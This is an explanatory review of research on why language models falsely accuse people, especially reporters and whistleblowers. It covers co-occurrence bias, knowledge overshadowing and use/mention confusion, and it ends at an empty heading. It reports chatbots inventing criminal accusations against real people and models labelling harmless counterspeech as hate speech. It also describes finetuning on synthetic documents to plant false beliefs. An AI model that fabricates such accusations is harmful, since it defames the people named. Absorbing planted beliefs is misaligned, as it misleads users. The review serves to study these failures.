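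The separation is not complete, because the models also learned some factual association from narrative text, though only weakly. When the researchers reset the upper two-thirds of LLaMA 3's layers and trained it on the same narrative text again, its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3%.

These experiments used very few facts and tested finetuning, not the much longer training that gives a model most of its knowledge. The difference was also smaller for real facts recently added to Wikipedia. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 answered 61.3% of multi-step questions about these facts correctly after training on ordinary statements and 74.6% after training on indirect text. A large corpus contains a well-known fact in many more than ten wordings, which probably helps a model learn it properly.

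Court reporting could mislead a model that learned the way the narrative-trained models did. Zhang and colleagues count a subject, relation and object as statistically co-occurring when the object appears in passages with the subject and relation more often than any alternative object does. Suppose Varnholt's court reports cover embezzlement more than any other crime. Then "Varnholt", "convicted" and "embezzlement" meet the definition, although no article states that she embezzled anything. A model that had learned only these statistics would tend to complete both "Varnholt was convicted of" and "Varnholt was not convicted of" with "embezzlement". This prediction goes beyond the experiment, in which every triple that co-occurred was also true within the invented world.

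### Rare facts and frequent names

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both the main entity in a trivia question and the one in its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

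People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, which suggests that rare questions aren't simply harder. To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another after removing all the matching documents for a sample of questions. The removed documents made up about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many matching documents.

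The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned from the co-occurrence or from statements of the fact. A document that says Dante was born in Florence contains both, so removing it removes both. In a sample of 300 matching documents that the researchers read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and 27% contained something relevant. The other 40% mentioned both entities, or appeared to, but didn't help answer the question. Documents of this kind matter most for false associations, but nobody has compared models trained with and without them.

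Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined the inside of language models as well as their answers. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers. For some relations, one fixed formula, o ≈ W·s + b, converts the numbers for any subject s into the numbers for its object o, such as a musician into the instrument they play. Merullo and colleagues scored each formula by how often they could use it to change the model's answer to one they had chosen, for example changing Miles Davis's instrument from the trumpet to the guitar.

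In the OLMo models, whose training corpus is public, this score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects co-occurred, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the objects alone. Relations reached a nearly perfect score once their subject-object pairs co-occurred on average about 1,000 times in the training corpus for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo model.

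The 0.82 describes how regularly a model encodes a relation, not how often the model is wrong. Models can also recall facts without such a formula. The larger OLMo model correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, although star and constellation co-occurred only about 21 times on average. A local reporter's name could easily appear with her newspaper that often, so a model might learn her occupation from modest coverage.

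Some later studies found even stronger links between frequency and correct recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo on 1,197 facts in twelve languages and found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's co-occurrence count and the probability of correct recall. That correlation is for facts grouped by frequency, and recall of individual facts is much harder to predict. In English, a rule that predicted correct recall only for facts with co-occurrences in more than 108 documents was right 82% of the time. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting correct recall for every fact would have been almost as accurate.

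For recall of scholarly references, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency with the size of the model in one formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. A smaller model therefore needs more text on a topic to match a larger one. In 16 models of known size, P and S together explained 60% of the variation in quality. S only approximates the amount of training text on a topic, because it is a count of publications rather than training documents.

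*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OLMo2-32B would confirm real marriages in which one partner's name appeared at least 100,000 times in the corpus and the other's at most 1,000 times. The model confirmed 70.9% of the marriages when the question began with the famous partner, but only 45.0% of them when it began with the obscure one. The difference disappeared for couples who were both famous. Because the test included only real marriages, it does not show how readily the model would confirm a false one. It does suggest that a question that starts from an obscure person, as Bernklau's did, retrieves less of what a model has learned.

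Frequency can also matter more at one stage of training than another. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models compare two entities, for example by choosing whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever name they had seen more often. Next they relied on the position of the names in the question. In the final stage, OLMo-2 models with 13 and 32 billion parameters relied on the actual areas, but those with 1 and 7 billion did not reach this stage.

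To test what causes the early preference for frequent names, Chan and colleagues trained small models on text in which all countries appeared about equally often. The preference became much weaker. Small models trained on naturally uneven text were still more accurate at the end of training when the correct answer was the more frequent name. The study measured how often single names appeared, so it is more about fame than co-occurrence. Still, it gives some reason to expect that larger models stop relying on simple frequency shortcuts on tasks they learn well.

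### Do current models have the bias?

No one appears to have repeated Kang and Choi's count for the leading commercial models. Outsiders cannot, because the developers do not publish their training corpora. The recent evidence comes from experiments that alter the training of open models and from tests of how commercial models behave.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) report the most direct of these experiments in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in one, and continued the training of three open models on text about them. They varied how unevenly the text linked one of the shared facts to the two people, then measured how far that fact tilted the model's choice towards the person it had appeared with more often. From even exposure to the most uneven, the tilt on their log-probability scale grew from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5, from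 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2, and from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3. Because the fact was equally true of both people, frequency alone had changed the preference.

Tong and colleagues also found strong associations in correct answers. They gave a model descriptions of real scientists and removed the effect of a single keyword, such as an award. Removing it shifted the model's choice between two scientists by an average of 0.453 when the model had been wrong and 0.500 when it had been right. An error seems to depend on whether the association outweighs the other evidence in the question. Researchers call the error knowledge overshadowing when a frequent pattern suppresses a detail that should have changed the answer. A PMI of 6.3 bits between Varnholt and "convicted" would therefore not be enough to predict that a model will accuse her.

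Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, come closest to testing current systems. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which now have newer versions. Each of the 2,925 questions described a scientist in a way that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. With web search off, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini to 37.2% for DeepSeek without its reasoning mode. Gemini had helped to write the questions, so its error rate may be artificially low.

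The models often made these mistakes even when they could state the relevant facts correctly. When Hu and colleagues asked about the decisive facts in separate questions, Claude, with little time to reason, answered both correctly in 61% of the cases it had got wrong. More reasoning cut Claude's overall error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%. Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt removed nearly all the errors, and six of the eight configurations then made none.

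Fame did not explain the mistakes. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but every configuration made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors came from particular associations, such as one between a person and an award. They could not confirm this because they had no way to measure how often the names and awards appeared together in the training data.

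If profiles in the prompt work so well, retrieval should protect a reporter whose role is clear on the retrieved page, though it may do so less reliably for well-known people. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models text that contradicted what they had memorised, such as a false capital for Poland. It found that larger models tended to keep to the memorised answer, as did models answering about more frequent subjects, with large differences between families of models. That is desirable when the text is wrong, but it could also lead a model to repeat a false association about a reporter when the retrieved page is correct.

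### From birthplaces to accusations

These studies covered capitals, birthplaces, marriages, scholarly references and the identities of scientists, but none tested accusations, so applying their results to false accusations is an inference.

Co-occurrence bias plausibly extends to crime, because it appeared across many relations in Kang and Choi's data and crime has no obvious feature that would exempt it. The bias was strongest where text rarely gives the correct answer and often contains a competing one. Crime reporting resembles this case, because articles often indicate the reporter's role only in the byline.

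An accusation is a different kind of mistake from a wrong birthplace. The words "Tim Mitchell was born in" already specify the relation, and London, although wrong, is the right type of answer. Bernklau typed only his name and his town, which specified no relation. Co-occurrence can explain which crime a model names after it has produced "was convicted of", but it is much less clear whether co-occurrence explains why the model started on a conviction at all. Post-training on sensitive personal information could also prevent some accusations, but would do little about wrong birthplaces.

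Even the prediction depends on the measure used. Suppose that Varnholt's newspaper appears in all 500 documents that contain her name and in 20,000 documents in total. By raw count and by conditional probability, her name is more strongly associated with the newspaper than with "convicted", so a model that followed either measure would be more likely to connect her with her employer. By PMI, "convicted" ranks higher, at 6.3 bits against log₂(1/0.02), or about 5.6 bits, for the newspaper. Kang and Choi's analysis of errors used raw counts, and on that measure the bias would favour the true answer about Varnholt.

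## How a model loses track of who did what

Articles about a crime usually contain enough information to tell the culprit from the person who exposed the crime. Often the distinction depends on a single word, such as "by", "reported" or "denied". A language model can fail to use that word at several stages. During training, the word may have too little effect on the model's weights. When the model reads a prompt containing the word, other words may outweigh it. When the model is used to label texts, for example as hateful or harmless, it may go by a text's vocabulary and ignore the writer's purpose. A model can do badly at one stage and well at another, so an experiment on classification is only weak evidence about training.

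### Bylines

Suppose an article opens with "By Ilse Varnholt" and then describes an embezzlement for 600 words without mentioning her again. In training, her name comes before nearly every word the model has to predict. If she mostly covers crime, words like "defendant" and "embezzled" are more likely to appear after her name, so linking them to it in the weights improves the model's predictions. The link can improve them even if the model doesn't store the reason for it, which is that she reports on crime.

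In a byline, the word "by" links a name to the article, but it is ambiguous because it can introduce an author or a culprit, as in "theft by an employee". The German "von", which opens many bylines, has the same ambiguity. Some websites omit the word and print only a name and a date.

On the other hand, a model can presumably learn from the enormous number of bylines in its training corpus that the person named at the top of an article wrote it and is seldom the criminal in it. That general knowledge may be enough to tell the reporter from the criminal when the article is in the prompt, but it is much less clear whether it also shapes what the weights store about one local reporter. All this is reasoning from how training works, not an experimental result. The experiments on overshadowing used statements that contained the deciding word, so they are closer to the whistleblower's case than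 to the reporter's.

### Knowledge overshadowing

A more frequent pattern can suppress a person's role even when a sentence states it outright. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this error. In one of its examples, a model asked to name a famous singer in North Korea answered Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer".

They describe the error with pairs of statements that share most of their words. A whistleblower fits the notation like this:

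| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X_share | The words that both statements contain | The manager who … the bribes paid to officials in Malaysia was later |
| x_a and Y_a | The distinguishing word and the ending of the frequent statement | approved; convicted |
| x_b and Y_b | The distinguishing word and the ending of the rare statement | reported; thanked |

Overshadowing occurs when a model reads about a manager who reported bribes and still produces "convicted" when describing the manager. This can happen even if every statement in the training text is true, because the model joins the start of one statement to the end of another.

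Two ratios describe how strong the competition is:

- relative popularity: P = m/n, where m is the number of frequent statements in the corpus and n the number of rare ones
- relative length: L = (length of X_share + length of x_b) / length of x_b, measured in tokens

If 100 texts cover the guilty managers and 2 cover the informant, P is 100/2 = 50. The example sentence has 12 shared words and 1 distinguishing word, so L is (12 + 1)/1 = 13 if each word counts as one token.

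The outcome is the relative hallucination rate, R = HR/RR. HR is how often the model wrongly produces "convicted" after "reported", and RR is how often it correctly produces "convicted" after "approved". If HR is 45% and RR is 90%, R is 0.5. An R of 1 means the role word made no difference, much as a negation ratio of 1 meant "not" made no difference.

Zhang and colleagues found that R followed what they call a log-linear law:

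R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

S is the size of the model, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, raising P from 2 to 4 adds as much to R as raising it from 50 to 100. The law cannot hold at every ratio, because the formula has no upper limit and R can hardly go much above 1.

The researchers trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens to control P and L exactly. The sequences had no meaning, so the models could not use earlier knowledge or copy somebody's false claim. P ranged from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100, and the researchers held each at 5 while they varied another quantity. They then finetuned existing models on artificial facts in ordinary language, such as the places and dates of events. The law they had fitted to random sequences predicted R in these tests with an average relative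 error of 8.0%.

An earlier paper from the group, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the rates themselves. These are the values of R for the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

| What the model had to recall | P = 10 | P = 50 | P = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an event happened | 45.7% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
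| Where an event happened | 51.2% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| A person's gender | 57.8% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| An answer that depended on "not" | 72.7% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| The ending of a random sequence | 78.5% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

The rates increase consistently from left to right, but they vary widely at any one ratio. At P = 50, the small model Pythia-410M had an R of 21.6% on the dates of events, while Mistral-7B had an R of 99.8% on random sequences.

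The whistleblower's P of 50 and L of 13 therefore suggest that a model is more likely to confuse the informant with the guilty managers than it would be if the press had covered both equally, but they do not show how often it will do so. The law has no formula that combines P and L, and both are hard to count in real journalism. For example, one article may describe the informant as the man who "reported" the bribes and the next as "the whistleblower whose evidence started the investigation". According to the law, longer descriptions should help, since with 4 distinguishing tokens and the same 12 shared ones, L falls from 13 to 4.

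The user's wording also matters. The law covers prompts that contain the distinguishing word, and someone who asks only "Who is Brian Hood?" has not supplied one. The name alone would then have to outweigh everything the model has learned about managers at companies that paid bribes.

### How far the law extends

The imbalance arises in training, but the error appears when the model gives too little weight to a word in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in models they had not trained. When they asked GPT-4o how likely a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box was to be alive, it correctly answered 0%. When they described the box at greater length, still including the word "dead", it answered 50%. The famous version of the thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive, had apparently overshadowed the word. This is a single example and GPT-4o is now an old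 model, but the longer prompt resembles a long article about bribery in which one word gives the informant's role.

A model may overlook a "not" even when affirmative mentions only modestly outnumber negative ones in its training data. When Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it answered Albert Einstein. By their count, its training corpus contained 11,365 affirmative mentions and 7,265 negative ones, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. They used only a few such questions, so the example does not show how common the error is.

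The finding about size is more surprising, because larger models usually make fewer mistakes. In the experiments with random sequences, R rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, from 160 million to 13 billion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress what they learn more efficiently and lose rare distinctions in the process. The evidence in the 2024 paper is less clear. Averaged over the four imbalance ratios, R was between 77.3% and 78.7% for the four smallest Pythia models (160 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and 82.1% for the largest (2.8 billion). Llama 2 and Mistral averaged about 90%, but they differ from Pythia in more than size.

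This trend can't safely be extended to today's leading models, which are far larger and can reason before they answer. When Hu and colleagues let Claude reason more, its errors on a similar task fell by about three quarters.

Zhang and colleagues also explain overshadowing theoretically, as a form of over-generalisation. They derive an upper bound on a model's error for the frequent pattern. One term of the bound, √(log(1/δ)/2m), shrinks as the number of examples m grows, where δ sets how certain the bound is. More examples make the model more reliable on the frequent pattern, and it then begins to apply that pattern where it does not belong. The bound covers only the frequent pattern, so the claim that the model does worse on the rare one as a result rests on the experiments. One of them supports the claim directly, since strengthening weight decay, a training setting that helps models generalise,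 also raised R.

Other researchers have looked for the same competition. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that models' wrong answers tended to be more popular than the right ones or more strongly associated with the subject of the question. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) tracked overshadowing during training by tracing the internal pathways through which competing facts reach the answer.

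P measures popularity by comparing how many statements support each pattern. This is different from a person's fame, which did not explain the errors that Hu and colleagues found. An obscure informant in a famous case could be at risk even if none of the guilty managers is well known, because the risk depends on how often the corpus links managers in that case with convictions.

### When the wording decides the answer

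Models do not always lose track of the words that state a person's role. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model on passages about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 and changed the words for what had happened to the suspects. Police said that 183 people in New South Wales faced legal action, including 24 charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson.

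Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that paired either number, 24 or 183, with either wording, arrests for arson or charges, then asked the trained models about the fires. Models trained on passages about arrests for arson claimed such arrests in 58.3% of answers when the number was 24 and 66.7% when it was 183. Models trained on passages about charges never made the claim, even with the inflated number. The models had learned the number and the wording separately, and the wording alone determined what they claimed had happened to the suspects. Each percentage comes from only 12 answers, but a difference between none and more than half is unlikely to be chance.

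This is compatible with the work on overshadowing, although the two seem to conflict. The new training text for each of Tian and Rizoiu's models used only one wording, so "charged" was not outnumbered by passages about arrests. The same might be true for a whistleblower whose case gets little other coverage. Overshadowing may be more likely in a well-known scandal, where most of the text is about the guilty.

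In a separate test, the researchers trained models on the misleading posts themselves. Of these models' 36 answers, 15 included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, while others kept the claim about arrests but gave 133, 18 or 13. In Hood's case, by contrast, the names and dates were correct but the role was wrong, so models do not always lose the same kind of detail first.

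Both tests concern training and involve an unnamed group of suspects. A model might treat an accusation against a named person differently, especially after post-training on sensitive information.

### Disclaimers in training documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a warning at the top of a document stops a model from learning the false claim in it. In their usual set-up, they finetuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 on 40,000 AI-written documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that presented an invented fact as true. They then tested whether the model "believed" the fact, meaning that it gave answers consistent with it, used it in other tasks and kept to it when challenged.

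In the test of warnings, every document began with a statement that it was synthetic text meant to make a language model believe something false. A stronger version of the warning also listed which parts were false.

The warnings weakened belief in what Slocum and colleagues call egregious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible falsehoods. These included technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, and false news, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022.

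When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models found the disclaimer and identified the contents as false. But the disclaimer did not stop them from absorbing the claim in training.

One change worked for every kind of fact. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents, and began each conversation with an instruction to pretend that the false claim was true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer gave answers that fitted the claim. Slocum and colleagues think training had changed only how the model plays a role. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents.

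A false accusation against a little-known person most resembles the story about Dustin Johnson. It is conceivable, and the model has little information that would contradict it. That is worrying for people such as Bernklau, who hesitated to go to the press because coverage would repeat the slander. But the test was much harsher than ordinary news coverage. After the warning, each document presented the claim as true throughout, whereas an article about a chatbot's error usually says in the same sentence that the accusation is false. Tian and Rizoiu's results give some reason to hope that wording inside the sentence has more influence than a separate warning. The amount of text also differed greatly. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models typically began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and few local reporters will ever be the subject of that many.

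Like these disclaimers, a byline is a few words at the top of a page that should change how a reader understands everything below. If a model can absorb a claim despite an explicit warning that it is false, "By Ilse Varnholt" might also have little influence on what the model stores about her. This is only an analogy, and nobody seems to have tested it.

### Roles and associations in the prompt

When retrieval gives the model an article, the model still has to track who did what as it reads. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared how four models represent sentences internally with how people judge the similarity of those sentences. People pay attention to roles, so they understand "the reporter accused the accountant" and "the accountant accused the reporter" as different events. In the models, the overall similarity of two sentences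 depended on their grammar but not on whether the same person was acting in both.

Some attention heads, components that pass information between words, did reliably capture who was acting on whom, whatever the grammar of the sentence. Denning and colleagues conclude that models can extract roles, but that roles influence the models' representations less than they influence human judgments. This helps explain why a model can correctly answer a direct question about an article and still mix up the people in a summary.

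If a model gives too little weight to roles, it may give too much to other words in the prompt. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this problem semantic leakage and measured it in 13 models in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* The title refers to a prompt that says a man likes yellow and asks for his job. A model may answer that he drives a school bus. One could defend this answer as a clumsy attempt to guess what kind of person he is.

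Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested that defence by stating one person's preference and asking about another person. In one version of their prompts, Henry likes koalas and the model must name Henry's favourite food. In another, the model must name Michael's instead. They compared each answer with one from a prompt that did not mention koalas and recorded which was closer in meaning to "koalas". Without leakage, the answer to the koala prompt should be closer about half the time. All nine models exceeded that rate even when the question was about Michael, and four leaked more then than when it was about Henry.

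A second experiment used places and activities that people associate with women or men. When asked the likely gender of someone walking down the street, the models answered "female" 14.2% of the time. This rose to 34.8% when the person walked past somewhere associated with women, such as a cosmetics store. Across all the places and activities, being near one shifted the answers 73% as much as taking part in it, for example by shopping at the store. In four of the models, being near one shifted the probabilities of "he" and "she" 81% as much as taking part.

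Chen and colleagues put the leaked concept in the prompt, so their findings concern how a model reads the text it is given. The findings seem to apply to a reporter like Varnholt, who covers many crimes and takes part in none. But the prompts never contained the correct answer, so the models had to guess, and any hint could sway them. An article that identifies Varnholt as its author leaves less to guess. The prompts were also just a sentence or two long, most of the models were small, and none of the questions concerned guilt. Leakage is therefore a more plausible cause of errors when a page leaves the reporter's role unclear than when the page states it.

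People make a related mistake. In *Spontaneous Trait Transference* (1998), the psychologist John Skowronski and colleagues showed that listeners come to associate a speaker with the traits that speaker describes in others. Someone who talks about another person's cruelty may come across as slightly cruel. These associations lasted and affected how participants rated the speakers. They formed even when participants had no logical reason to draw conclusions about the speaker, which suggested that simple association was responsible.

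The human effect is closer to what happens when a model is trained than when it reads a text, because the link forms in memory and influences a later judgment. It is also milder than a role reversal, since the shift in participants' impressions of the speakers was much weaker than a belief that the speakers had done what they described. The similarity suggests that a messenger might become associated with the qualities of the message for reasons that are not peculiar to language models, though it does not show that models and people make the mistake for the same reason.

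### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes that a vaccine is dangerous uses the claim, while someone who writes that it is wrong to call the vaccine dangerous only mentions it. Reporters, researchers and campaigners often have to mention harmful things.

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested the distinction with pairs of texts. One text in each pair contained hate speech or misinformation, and the other was a reply that opposed it, often repeating some of its words. When asked whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation.

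They also gave the models a more practical task, which was to decide whether each text was itself hateful or misinformation. These are the shares of harmless replies that the models labelled as harmful:

| Model | Replies labelled as hate speech | Replies labelled as misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 10.2% |

GPT-4 wrongly labelled 15.8% of the replies as harmful when it had confused mention with use, compared with 4.5% when it had not. This correlation doesn't show that one error caused the other, since some texts may be harder in both respects.

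GPT-4 mislabelled 25.0% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation if they contained quotation marks, and 9.8% if they did not, even though quotation marks should make a mention obvious. Gligorić and colleagues had expected this, because people who quote directly tend to repeat harsher language. Strong words of disapproval, such as "lying" and "misleading", were more common in the replies that the models classified correctly. Court reporters are supposed to be neutral and generally avoid such words, so their articles may lack the signals that helped these models.

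The study tested how models classify texts, not how they describe who did what, so its error rates cannot be applied to biographies. Classification errors can still reverse roles in practice. If a platform removes a reply opposing hatred because a model labelled it hate speech, the platform treats the person who wrote it as someone who spread hatred.

Gligorić and colleagues reduced these errors by adding a definition of use and mention to the prompt, giving a few examples, and telling GPT-4 to reason step by step before choosing a label. The share of replies it wrongly labelled as hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, and the share it wrongly labelled as misinformation fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. Its detection of real hate speech fell only slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6%. GPT-4 could evidently distinguish use from mention much better than it did by default, but it needed a prompt that pointed out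 the difference. Someone looking up a reporter by name will not think to include that.

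## Are people who study or oppose harms at higher risk?

People who report, study or oppose harms mention them constantly, so a model that confuses mention with use might mistake these people for wrongdoers more often than it does others. One can set this suspicion out as an argument with four premises:

1. The names of people who report, study or oppose a harm co-occur with words for that harm unusually often.
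2. Language models absorb co-occurrence during training.
3. Where text seldom states a person's role, co-occurrence determines what the model outputs about them.
4. Safeguards do not catch the resulting accusations.

If all four premises are true, people who study, report or oppose harms run a higher risk of false association. For now, this conclusion depends on the premises alone, because nobody seems to have published a study comparing how often models falsely accuse people in different roles. The known cases can't show whether the risk is higher, because nobody has counted the reporters and whistleblowers whom the models described correctly.

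### Higher than whose risk?

The chance of a false accusation has three parts:

P(accusation) = P(answer) × P(error | answer) × P(accusation | error)

For a model to falsely accuse someone, it has to answer a question about the person instead of declining, the answer has to contain an error, and the error has to be an accusation.

The average person is partly protected because models often decline to answer questions about them. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about "Michael Batkin", a name it did not recognise. Models are more likely to answer questions about people whose names they recognise, and therefore more likely to make errors about them. If court reporters turned out to be at higher risk than the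 average person, that might be entirely because they are better known.

A better comparison is with equally well-known people in harmless fields, such as a gardening columnist with as many bylines as the invented court reporter Ilse Varnholt. A model should answer questions about the two women at similar rates and make a similar number of mistakes about each. If the argument is right, a larger share of the mistakes about Varnholt should be accusations.

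*Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) gives the example of an AI-generated quotation in which Reuben Binns, described as a professor at Cambridge, explains that robots can mimic emotions but cannot feel them. Binns never said this, but the quotation is harmless and accuses nobody. An invented quotation from a scholar of terrorism could do much more damage.

Even so, models also generate false accusations against people who have no professional connection with crime. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence.

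### Are their names near the harm in the training text?

A court reporter's name is on every court report she writes, but it may be missing from the training data, because developers process web pages before training and this may remove the byline. The first premise is therefore less certain than it seems.

*Infini-News* (2026), a searchable collection of 1.3 billion news articles for researchers, shows how this could happen. Its software removes menus and advertisements, extracts each article's text, title, author and date separately, and keeps the text, title, date, web address and some added metadata. If a developer prepared training text this way and used only the title and text, the model would be trained on Varnholt's reports without her name, and the reports would create no association between her and the crimes.

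*Infini-News* is not a training corpus, however, and the developers of the leading commercial models do not publish how they treat bylines. Reporters' names also appear in places that such software may not clean up, including lists of articles and posts that share a report. The premise is more likely to hold for whistleblowers and campaigners, whose names appear in the article's text, than for the reporters who write it.

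### Do models absorb the association?

The experiments on birthplaces and invented people support the second premise for ordinary facts. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence that a strong association can interfere with what a model knows about an individual. The researchers created profiles of 20,000 invented people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute linked to it, and otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers trained small models, with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, on half of the profiles. As ρ rose, the models became worse at recalling facts about people in their training data, and the larger models were not noticeably more robust.

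Surnames in this experiment were useful clues, though, and a model that followed them would often be right. What a model learns from bylines in general is evidence against accusing a reporter. The second premise therefore doesn't by itself favour an accusation against Varnholt, unless the words around her name outweigh that general pattern.

General patterns give a whistleblower less protection, because most of the managers whom articles name in a bribery scandal are suspects.

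### When does co-occurrence determine the answer?

Current models can follow a text closely even when it contradicts what they have memorised. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, wrote short passages about ordinary people who shared a name with one of 995 public figures. Some passages contradicted the facts about the famous person, for example by making the namesake a plumber in Winnipeg. Others left out the relevant facts and mentioned only a detail such as joining a choir. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna had to label the person's occupation, age, country and gender from the passage alone.

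When a passage contradicted what a model had learned in training, none of the three models ever chose the label it had learned. This is a serious objection to the third premise, at least when a chatbot has an article that states the person's role. But when the passage left the facts out, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in a famous person's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it gave the same occupation to people with made-up names. The differences were 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country.

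An article that identifies Varnholt only in its byline is closer to the passages that left the facts out, so the premise may still hold for her. The parallel is imperfect because 98.6% of GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported labels were true of the famous person, so the model was recalling facts correctly and applying them where it should not have. A false association with Varnholt would require the model to recall something untrue. Wang and Song also report these effects on labels for only one of the three models.

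The premise is also too narrow. Zhang and colleagues showed that a frequent pattern can suppress a distinguishing word in the prompt, so a whistleblower may be at risk even if every article states their role.

The second and third premises also tend not to hold for the same person. A model needs a fair amount of text to associate a name with a harm, but people who get a lot of coverage usually have profiles and encyclopedia entries that describe their work. If the argument is right, the risk should be highest for people whose names appear often but rarely with a description of their role.

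### Do safeguards catch the accusation?

Safeguards seem to work fairly well for private individuals. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which presents a family of open models, tested what happens when a user looks for information about a real private person. The models refused in the vast majority of cases. When they answered, they added disclaimers or wrote something that nobody could reasonably connect with a real person. They almost always rejected questions that assumed a nonexistent lawsuit, except in a language with little training text. Results varied a good deal between languages and names, and the test did not compare people by role.

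Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and that an internal signal for known names switches this default off. The signal can misfire when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, and the model then makes up an answer. The default may therefore not protect a reporter with hundreds of bylines. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had earlier found similar signals in other models. Artificially strengthening these signals could make a model refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent details about unfamiliar ones.

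A model can carry such a signal with almost no effect on its answers. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with questions about famous, obscure and invented athletes. The models' internal activity separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly, but the models declined to answer only twice in 2,520 responses. Under strict grading, the largest model described only 19 of the 42 famous athletes correctly every time, and the smallest described none. These models have at most 11 billion parameters, and commercial chatbots decline much more readily.

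Other safeguards look for signs that a model is unsure. Wang and colleagues tested these on factual questions, using Wikipedia to measure how often the names in a question co-occurred with those in the model's answer. Models, including GPT-5, were more confident and consistent when the names co-occurred more often. In two open models, most methods for detecting false answers did barely better than chance on the questions with the most co-occurrence. In the experiment with invented people, models trained to refuse were also less likely to answer "I don't know" about someone they had never seen when surnames were strongly linked to attributes. A false accusation that rests on a strong association might therefore be particularly hard to detect.

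This does not apply to every safeguard. A model that has learned not to state anyone's criminal record without a source can decline even when its confidence in an answer is high. But chatbots have generally moved towards answering. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots and found that their refusal rate on questions about the news fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, after they gained live web search. The share of answers that repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35%. The fourth premise is probably true for some recognisable names and false for most unknown ones.

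### Rare facts and rewarded guesses

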